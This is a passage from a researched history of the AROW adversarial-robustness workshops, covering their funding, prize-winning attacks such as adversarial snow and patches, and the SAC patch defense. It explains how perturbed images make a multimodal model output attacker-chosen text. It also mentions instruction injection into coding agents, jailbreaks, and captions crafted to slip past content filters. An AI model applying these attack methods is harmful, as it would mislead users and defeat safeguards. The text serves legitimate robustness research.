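CHAT improved every figure, including accuracy without an attack, which defenses often reduce, but the gains under attack are small. At 8/255 the better network still misidentified about 94 photographs in 100, and its typical mistake was between the wrong family and the wrong order. The rows with and without CHAT use different training settings because the team picked the best settings for each. With identical settings, CHAT raised accuracy under attack from 11.1 to 12.2 percent.

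A family tree is also an imperfect measure of harm. The death cap and the edible Caesar's mushroom belong to the same genus, so confusing them would count as the mildest possible error. For surveillance or driving, someone would have to build a tree that reflects how harmful each mistake is.

### The 2022 committee and speakers

The third workshop was a full-day online event on October 23, 2022, according to ECCV's workshop list (2022). The conference took place in Tel Aviv. ECCV's *Workshops & Tutorials Program Guide* (2022) lists 18 organizers: Angtian Wang, Yutong Bai, Adam Kortylewski, Cihang Xie, Alan Yuille, Xinyun Chen, Judy Hoffman, Wieland Brendel, Matthias Hein, Hang Su, Dawn Song, Jun Zhu, Philippe Burlina, Rama Chellappa, Yinpeng Dong, Yingwei Li, Ju He and Alexander Robey. Wang and Bai were the contacts.

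The web page of the AROW workshop (2022) lists four speakers: Hima Lakkaraju of Harvard, Olga Russakovsky of Princeton, and two of the organizers, Xie and Yuille. The topics now included "unrestricted" attacks, which are not limited to small perturbations, and "unforeseen adversaries", whose methods the defender does not know in advance.

### Prizes for larger attacks

The AROW workshop made the same shift a condition of its three best-paper awards, worth $10,000 each, which were for work on threats "beyond small l_p perturbations". An l_p norm measures the size of a change, for example by the largest change to any single pixel value. The workshop suggested fog and snow optimized to fool a model, adversarial patches, elastic distortions and new kinds of attack. It wanted attacks that people could see, attacks that defenders had not prepared for, or both. The 2021 best paper would probably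 not have qualified, nor would most work that uses AutoAttack, a standard test of robustness to small perturbations that Hein, one of the organizers, had co-written.

The money came from the Future Fund, a fund of the FTX Foundation that aimed to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Its regranting program gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each, which they could grant largely as they saw fit. Fund staff checked their choices mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours. In its June 2022 update on the program, the FTX Future Fund (2022) included the $30,000 for AROW among 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million.

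The fund explained that the winning papers should have "higher relevance to long-term threat models than usual adversarial robustness papers". It did not elaborate, but its reasoning was probably that someone trying to defeat a powerful future system has no reason to keep changes to its input invisible or to use a method that its designers trained it to resist.

Open Philanthropy, another funder concerned with AI risk, had already supported more conventional work by one of the organizers. Its *UC Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research* describes a three-year, $265,000 grant for Xie's research on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety".

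The workshop's page does not list the winners, but two universities announced theirs. VIS(US) (2022), a visualization institute at the University of Stuttgart, reported an award for "Attacking Motion Estimation with Adversarial Snow", by Jenny Schmalfuss, Lukas Mehl and Andrés Bruhn. Their program places realistic snowflakes in the 3D scene shown in a video, moves them like real snow, and adjusts them until a network estimates the motion incorrectly. The result looks like ordinary snow but can make a network detect no motion where something is moving.

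The snow did the most damage to methods that had resisted small l_p perturbations well. Those methods should have suffered least if resisting small changes were a first step toward resisting larger natural ones. This is the most direct evidence from either workshop against relying on pixel-level scores, although it comes from one kind of attack on one task. Schmalfuss also presented a conventional small-budget attack on optical flow at the main conference that week. The leading methods were particularly vulnerable to it, so small-budget tests can still expose weaknesses that don't show up in accuracy scores.

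The other known winner was "Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems", by Yaniv Nemcovsky and colleagues at the Technion in Haifa (Taub Faculty of Computer Science, 2022). Visual odometry estimates a camera's own movement from its images, and drones and robots use it to navigate. A patch placed in the scene corrupts that estimate, which could send a drone off course. Any third winner is unknown.

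FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund, filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, nineteen days after the workshop. The Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that the fund probably could not honor many of its commitments. The AROW grant was on the fund's list of completed grants by June, so the organizers may already have received the money. Stuttgart's announcement, dated November 16, mentions the award but no payment. Whether the winners were paid remains unconfirmed.

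### Chellappa's defense against patches

In 2022, Chellappa published two works related to the workshop's subject. *Can We Trust AI?*, written with the journalist Eric Niiler, introduces general readers to AI's history, uses and pitfalls. The other is a paper presented at CVPR that June on adversarial patches, one of the threats on the workshop's prize list.

Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*, proposed a defense for object detectors, programs that draw a labeled box around each object in an image. Chellappa was one of five authors, from Johns Hopkins and Maryland, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency funded the work. The defense, SAC, finds the patch and blacks it out before the detector processes the image:

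1. A small network, the segmenter, marks every pixel that it thinks belongs to a patch. It first learns from 55,000 images with patches designed to fool the detector.
2. The segmenter then trains against patches designed to fool the segmenter itself.
3. When an image arrives, a completion step compares the marked pixels with every possible square of several sizes. It covers every square that matches closely enough.
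4. The program blacks out the covered area and passes the image to the detector, which needs no retraining.

The completion step comes with a guarantee. For a square patch with sides of s pixels, let d be the number of pixels on which the segmenter's marks and the true patch disagree. The step covers the whole patch if

$$\frac{d}{s^2}\le\gamma$$

where γ is the tolerance and s is one of the sizes the program checks. A patch of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 pixels, so with a tolerance of 0.2 the segmenter could get 2,000 of them wrong and the program would still cover the patch. A higher tolerance also covers more of the image that is not patch. The program therefore starts with a low tolerance and raises it only if no square matches.

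The table gives results on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, for a patch of that size. The score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds objects, labels them correctly and places the boxes accurately.

| Defense | No attack | Attack on detector only | Attack on detector and defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Adversarial training | 40.2 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
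| JPEG compression | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 |
| Local gradient smoothing | 42.7 | 35.2 | 15.9 |
| SAC | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 |

The last column matters most because JPEG compression and smoothing look effective until the attacker takes them into account. Liu and colleagues attacked them with the gradient shortcut that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had used against Defense-GAN. SAC lost only one point to the strongest attack Liu's team could find. Someone else might find a stronger one, as happened with Defense-GAN. SAC's guarantee also no longer applies once an attacker pushes the segmenter's errors past the tolerance.

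Most of SAC's robustness came from the second training step, which trained the segmenter against its own attacker. With only the first step, SAC scored 18.7 under attack, about the same as adversarial training. The second step raised the score to 40.5, and the completion step added the last 3.5 points. SAC also worked on patches shaped like circles, triangles and other shapes, even though its segmenter was trained on squares. It did less well on fainter patches, which were harder for the segmenter to detect.

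To test SAC on physical patches, the team used APRICOT, a set of 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches, and marked the exact outline of each patch by hand. They trained the segmenter on photographs of 54 patches and tested it on the other six. SAC cut the share of successful attacks from 7.97 to 2.17 percent. The test set had only 138 photographs, so the number of successful attacks fell from 11 to 3. The patches also targeted other detectors, which helps explain why so few worked even without a defense. With adversarial training on digital patches, attacks succeeded slightly more often than with no defense.

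## The 2023 workshop, what followed, and the effect on the research community

The fourth AROW workshop met in Paris on October 2, 2023, during ICCV. AROW (2023) lists eight invited talks, 12 long papers and six extended abstracts. In their introduction, the organizers were more critical of small perturbations than they had been in 2020 or 2021, writing that such changes seriously reduce accuracy but remain some way from real-world conditions.

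The committee had 19 members, including Vikash Sehwag and Mo Zhou. Eight of the 19 were from Johns Hopkins. Chellappa was on the Johns Hopkins faculty by then, but it is unconfirmed whether he was on the committee, and the conference's workshop list names no organizers. He gave no invited talk and wrote none of the papers or abstracts.

The titles in CVF's *Workshop on Adversarial Robustness in the Real World* (2023) are closer to the workshop's theme than those of 2020 and 2021. One mentions weather, another covers optical flaws in camera lenses, and a third covers bright reflections that fool a classifier. Four of the 12 papers deal with models that connect images and language. One of these defends CLIP against typographic attacks, in which a written word placed on an object makes the model misidentify the object.

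### Talks about real attackers

Mikel Rodriguez of DeepMind opened the day with "Some lessons learned from observing real-world attacks against vision systems". That afternoon Florian Tramèr of ETH Zürich gave a talk called "Where are the real-world attacks?"

The two titles may conflict less than they seem to. People who get past machine-learning systems in practice mostly use simple tactics, and security teams have had little reason to prioritize adversarial examples. So one speaker could have many attacks to describe while another found none of the gradient-based attacks common in the research literature.

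Tramèr's question had come up at AROW before. In *Adversarial attacks that matter*, slides with the same title as his talk at the second workshop, Carlini (2021) asked, "Do we have real attacks yet?" He scored earlier work on its ideas, whether it attacked a real system, and its threat model, and gave the first examples one tick and two crosses.

The other talks were more technical. Yinpeng Dong of Tsinghua University spoke about vision models in the 3D world, Sharon Yixuan Li of the University of Wisconsin-Madison about data unlike a model's training data, and Caner Hazirbas of Meta about new datasets for finding weaknesses. Liwei Wang of Peking University stated his conclusion in his title, "Robust Generalization Requires Exponentially Large Neural Networks". Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen gave a talk called "Adversarial Robustness – the good and the ugly" and also had a paper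 in the proceedings.

### An attack on the model's user

That paper is *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Schlarmann and Hein, 2023). A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data so that it can serve many purposes, and a multi-modal one handles more than one kind of input, here images and text. Other researchers had recently shown that a malicious user could make such a model produce toxic text by feeding it a doctored image. Schlarmann and Hein instead considered an honest user who asks a model about an image from the internet, unaware that someone has altered the image to control the answer.

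This gives the attacker a reason to keep the change small, since a user who noticed it might not trust the answer. Schlarmann and Hein used budgets of 1/255 and 4/255. Image files usually store each color value on a scale from 0 to 255, so the smaller budget allows a change of one step.

They attacked OpenFlamingo, an open-source model with 9 billion parameters that joins an image encoder to a language model. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the image and the text so far. To make the model write a chosen sentence ŷ of m tokens, the attacker solves

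$$\min_{\delta}\; -\sum_{l=1}^{m}\log p(\hat y_l \mid \hat y_{<l},\,z,\,x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

Here z is the user's prompt, x is the image and δ is the change to it. Minimizing the sum makes every token of the chosen sentence likely, given the tokens before it. An attacker who only wants a wrong answer uses a correct caption instead and maximizes the sum. Both versions need the model's gradients, so this is a white-box attack.

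The table shows the results when the attacker wanted only a wrong answer. Each test used 1,000 examples and 500 gradient steps, the most that Schlarmann and Hein could run. CIDEr measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions written by people. Its minimum is 0, and the best captioning model at the time scored 155 on COCO.

| Test | No attack | Budget 1/255 | Budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
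| COCO captions (CIDEr) | 84.0 | 9.6 | 1.7 |
| Flickr30k captions (CIDEr) | 59.6 | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| OK-VQA questions (% correct) | 34.7 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| VizWiz questions (% correct) | 17.9 | 3.1 | 2.1 |

When Schlarmann and Hein randomly shuffled human captions among COCO photographs, the captions scored about 3. So at the larger budget, the model's captions fitted worse than captions written for other pictures. At the smaller budget, the model described grazing horses as a giraffe trying to drink from a bucket.

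Making the model write a particular sentence was harder. At 1/255, "Please reset your password" appeared in the output for 52 percent of images, and at 4/255 it appeared for all of them. A longer sentence about a person suffering severe side effects after vaccination appeared for 4 percent of images at 1/255 and 84 percent at 4/255.

These figures probably understate the danger from an attacker who runs more steps. In a trial on 100 images at the smaller budget, the success rate rose from 12 percent after 100 steps to 56 percent after 500 and 83 percent after 5,000. Showing the model four other images with captions before the question did little to protect it. If the attacker could alter those images too, the password message succeeded 86 percent of the time at 1/255.

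The workshop had spent three years moving away from tiny pixel changes, and this paper makes a better case for studying them than most, because it gives the attacker a motive for keeping the changes small. But Schlarmann and Hein demonstrated the attack only on OpenFlamingo, whose weights are public. They did not test whether the altered images would also fool a closed commercial model, or whether they would still work after the resizing and compression that many websites apply. They also documented no case of anyone using the attack, so Tramèr's question still applied.

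### The workshops at CVPR after 2020

No fifth AROW is known to have taken place, but CVPR has hosted a workshop on adversarial machine learning every year since 2020. The workshop's organizers called the 2023 edition the third, so their count omits one of the three earlier editions.

| Year | Theme | Organizers known to have helped run AROW |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Real-world vision systems and online challenges | 4 of 9 |
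| 2022 | "Devil and Angel in Adversarial Machine Learning" | Unconfirmed |
| 2023 | "Art of Robustness" | 7 of 14 |
| 2024 | Robustness of foundation models | Unconfirmed |
| 2025 | "Foundation Models + X" | 4 of 14 |
| 2026 | Safety of vision-language agents | 5 |

Chellappa is not among this workshop's listed organizers for 2021 (CVPR's schedule), 2023 (CVPR's *The 3rd Workshop of Adversarial Machine Learning on Computer Vision*), 2025 (CVPR's *The 5th Workshop of Adversarial Machine Learning on Computer Vision*) or 2026 (AdvML@CV). CVPR's *The 4th Workshop of Adversarial Machine Learning on Computer Vision* (2024) lists only Aishan Liu, so the rest of that year's committee is unconfirmed, as is the 2022 committee.

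The 2021 schedule lists Chellappa as an organizer of the AI City Challenge, a competition on analyzing traffic video. He had helped organize the 2020 workshop on fair, data-efficient and trusted computer vision, but the schedule does not list him under the second one in 2021. Of the other events he is known to have helped organize, the 2020 workshop is the closest to the subject of robustness.

The subject of the CVPR series changed quickly after 2023. In the call for papers, CVPR (2024), the organizers wrote that AI had entered a new era with foundation models, and they listed the robustness of those models as the first topic. The next call, CVPR (2025), narrowed this to foundation models built for one field, such as driving or medicine. By 2026 the theme was agents, which use a foundation model to perceive, plan and act.

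Agents widen the threat model because they might carry out an instruction that an attacker has hidden in something they see or read. An image classifier can only give a wrong label, and a person or another program decides what to do about it. The 2026 organizers therefore added injected instructions and jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its makers' restrictions) to pixel changes as threats. SkillJect, one of the three papers they honored, is about injecting instructions into coding agents, a topic some distance from computer vision.

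Research on physical attacks continued. CVF's *The 5th Workshop of Adversarial Machine Learning on Computer Vision* (2025) includes a paper on shadows that mislead a system reading traffic signs, and CVF's *The 6th Workshop of Adversarial Machine Learning on Computer Vision* (2026) includes two more on the same subject. Pedram MohajerAnsari, Amir Salarpour and Mert Pesé worked on all three, so this is one team's project more than a trend.

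The 2026 organizers also ran a contest on attacks against multi-modal agents, in two rounds between March and May. The contest report, *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026), has more than 30 authors.

### Whether AROW built a community

Several participants returned to the workshops in new roles, as one would expect if the workshops had built a community. Judy Hoffman and Alexander Robey spoke in 2020 and joined the committee in 2022. Hein and Dong moved from the 2022 committee to the 2023 speakers' list. Bernard Ghanem, who shared the 2020 best-paper award, co-authored an extended abstract in 2023. Six of the 12 organizers of 2020 also served again in 2022: Kortylewski, Xie, Yuille, Brendel, Li and Chellappa.

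The best single piece of evidence comes from outside the series. AAAI's *Workshop on Reliability of Vision and Multi-Modal Models in the Real World* (2025) took place at a general AI conference and had ten organizers. Seven of them had a link to AROW:

| Organizer in 2025 | Earlier part in AROW |
|---|---|
| Sravanti Addepalli | Reviewer, 2020 |
| Jenny Schmalfuss | Best-paper award, 2022 |
| Vikash Sehwag | Organizer, 2023 |
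| Jindong Gu | Author, 2023 |
| Margret Keuper | Author, 2023 |
| Shashank Agnihotri | Author, 2023 |
| Julia Grabinski | Author, 2023 |

Schmalfuss's biography for that event mentions her AROW award, and Sehwag's mentions his work as an AROW organizer. Both evidently thought their colleagues valued the series. The workshop's name also combines AROW's "real world" with the newer interest in multi-modal models.

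But the same group could plausibly have come together without AROW, because most of these people had other ways to meet. Keuper, Agnihotri and Grabinski belonged to the same research group. Sehwag had organized the 2023 CVPR workshop with Francesco Croce, another of the ten, and Croce had been Hein's doctoral student.

The makeup of the 2022 AROW committee is a similar reason for doubt. Twelve of its 18 members had not organized the 2020 edition. Of these, four (Xinyun Chen, Dawn Song, Hang Su and Jun Zhu) had run the CVPR workshop in 2021, and two (Hoffman and Robey) had given talks at the first AROW. By that count, AROW recruited more new organizers from its sister workshop than from its past speakers, though some of the other new members may have attended AROW or reviewed for it.

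Researchers also held workshops on adversarial robustness before AROW and outside it. The organizers of a 2023 workshop at ICLR, a machine learning conference, listed eight related workshops going back to 2017, including AROW. A separate series, *New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning (AdvML-Frontiers)*, had reached its third edition at the NeurIPS conference by 2024. None of that edition's ten organizers had been on the AROW committees of 2020 or 2022, so the field could support a second group of organizers with little help from the first.

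Other workshops had also taken up AROW's themes. ICCV (2023) scheduled workshops that week on self-driving cars in unfamiliar conditions, images unlike the training data, and models that work in some parts of the world but not others. Researchers studying how models handle snow or unusual viewpoints no longer needed AROW to find an audience.

Lists of organizers are weak evidence in any case, because they can name the same person for several simultaneous workshops, which nobody could attend in full. ECCV's *Workshops & Tutorials* (2022) lists Hoffman as an organizer of three workshops that all ran for most of October 23. It also lists Kortylewski under both AROW and the Robust Vision Challenge, which ran at the same hours.

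The number of papers did not grow either. AROW published 14 long papers in 2020, 16 in 2021 and 12 in 2023; the 2022 figure is unconfirmed. The CVPR series was no larger, with 11 papers in CVF's *The 4th Workshop of Adversarial Machine Learning on Computer Vision* (2024), nine the next year and seven in 2026. The 2026 organizers wrote that their previous five workshops had attracted "thousands of submissions, participants", which may include contest entries. These totals are a poor measure of influence, since authors often prefer to publish at the main conference, but they don't indicate that a community was forming around either series.

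AROW seems to have given an existing network another regular place to meet and to have helped some younger researchers, most clearly Schmalfuss. Showing that it created the network would require evidence such as first-time collaborations that began at the workshops.

### Robustness in vision in 2026

The attack that Schlarmann and Hein described still works on undefended models. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tests LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images. Attacks meant to produce a specific caption succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time.

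Defenses have improved. After the Paris paper, Schlarmann, Hein and colleagues developed FARE, one of the defenses in the comparison. It retrains the image encoder so that small changes to a picture have less effect on what the language model receives. FARE resisted some targeted attacks at smaller budgets, but most succeeded at 8/255. The 2026 paper proposed two training methods that suppressed these attacks and kept the captions good. Defense-GAN also looked strong in its creators' own tests, so the new methods need to be tested against attacks designed to break them.

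Attacks confined to a small part of the image also remain effective. Many vision models cut a picture into a grid of tiles before processing it. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) changed only 7 of 577 tiles, about 1.2 percent of the image, and made captioning models produce a chosen caption 94 to 96 percent of the time. The captions could be offensive, or use slang chosen to evade content filters. Like the printed patches of 2017, the attack is universal, meaning that the attacker does not have to design a new pattern for each picture.
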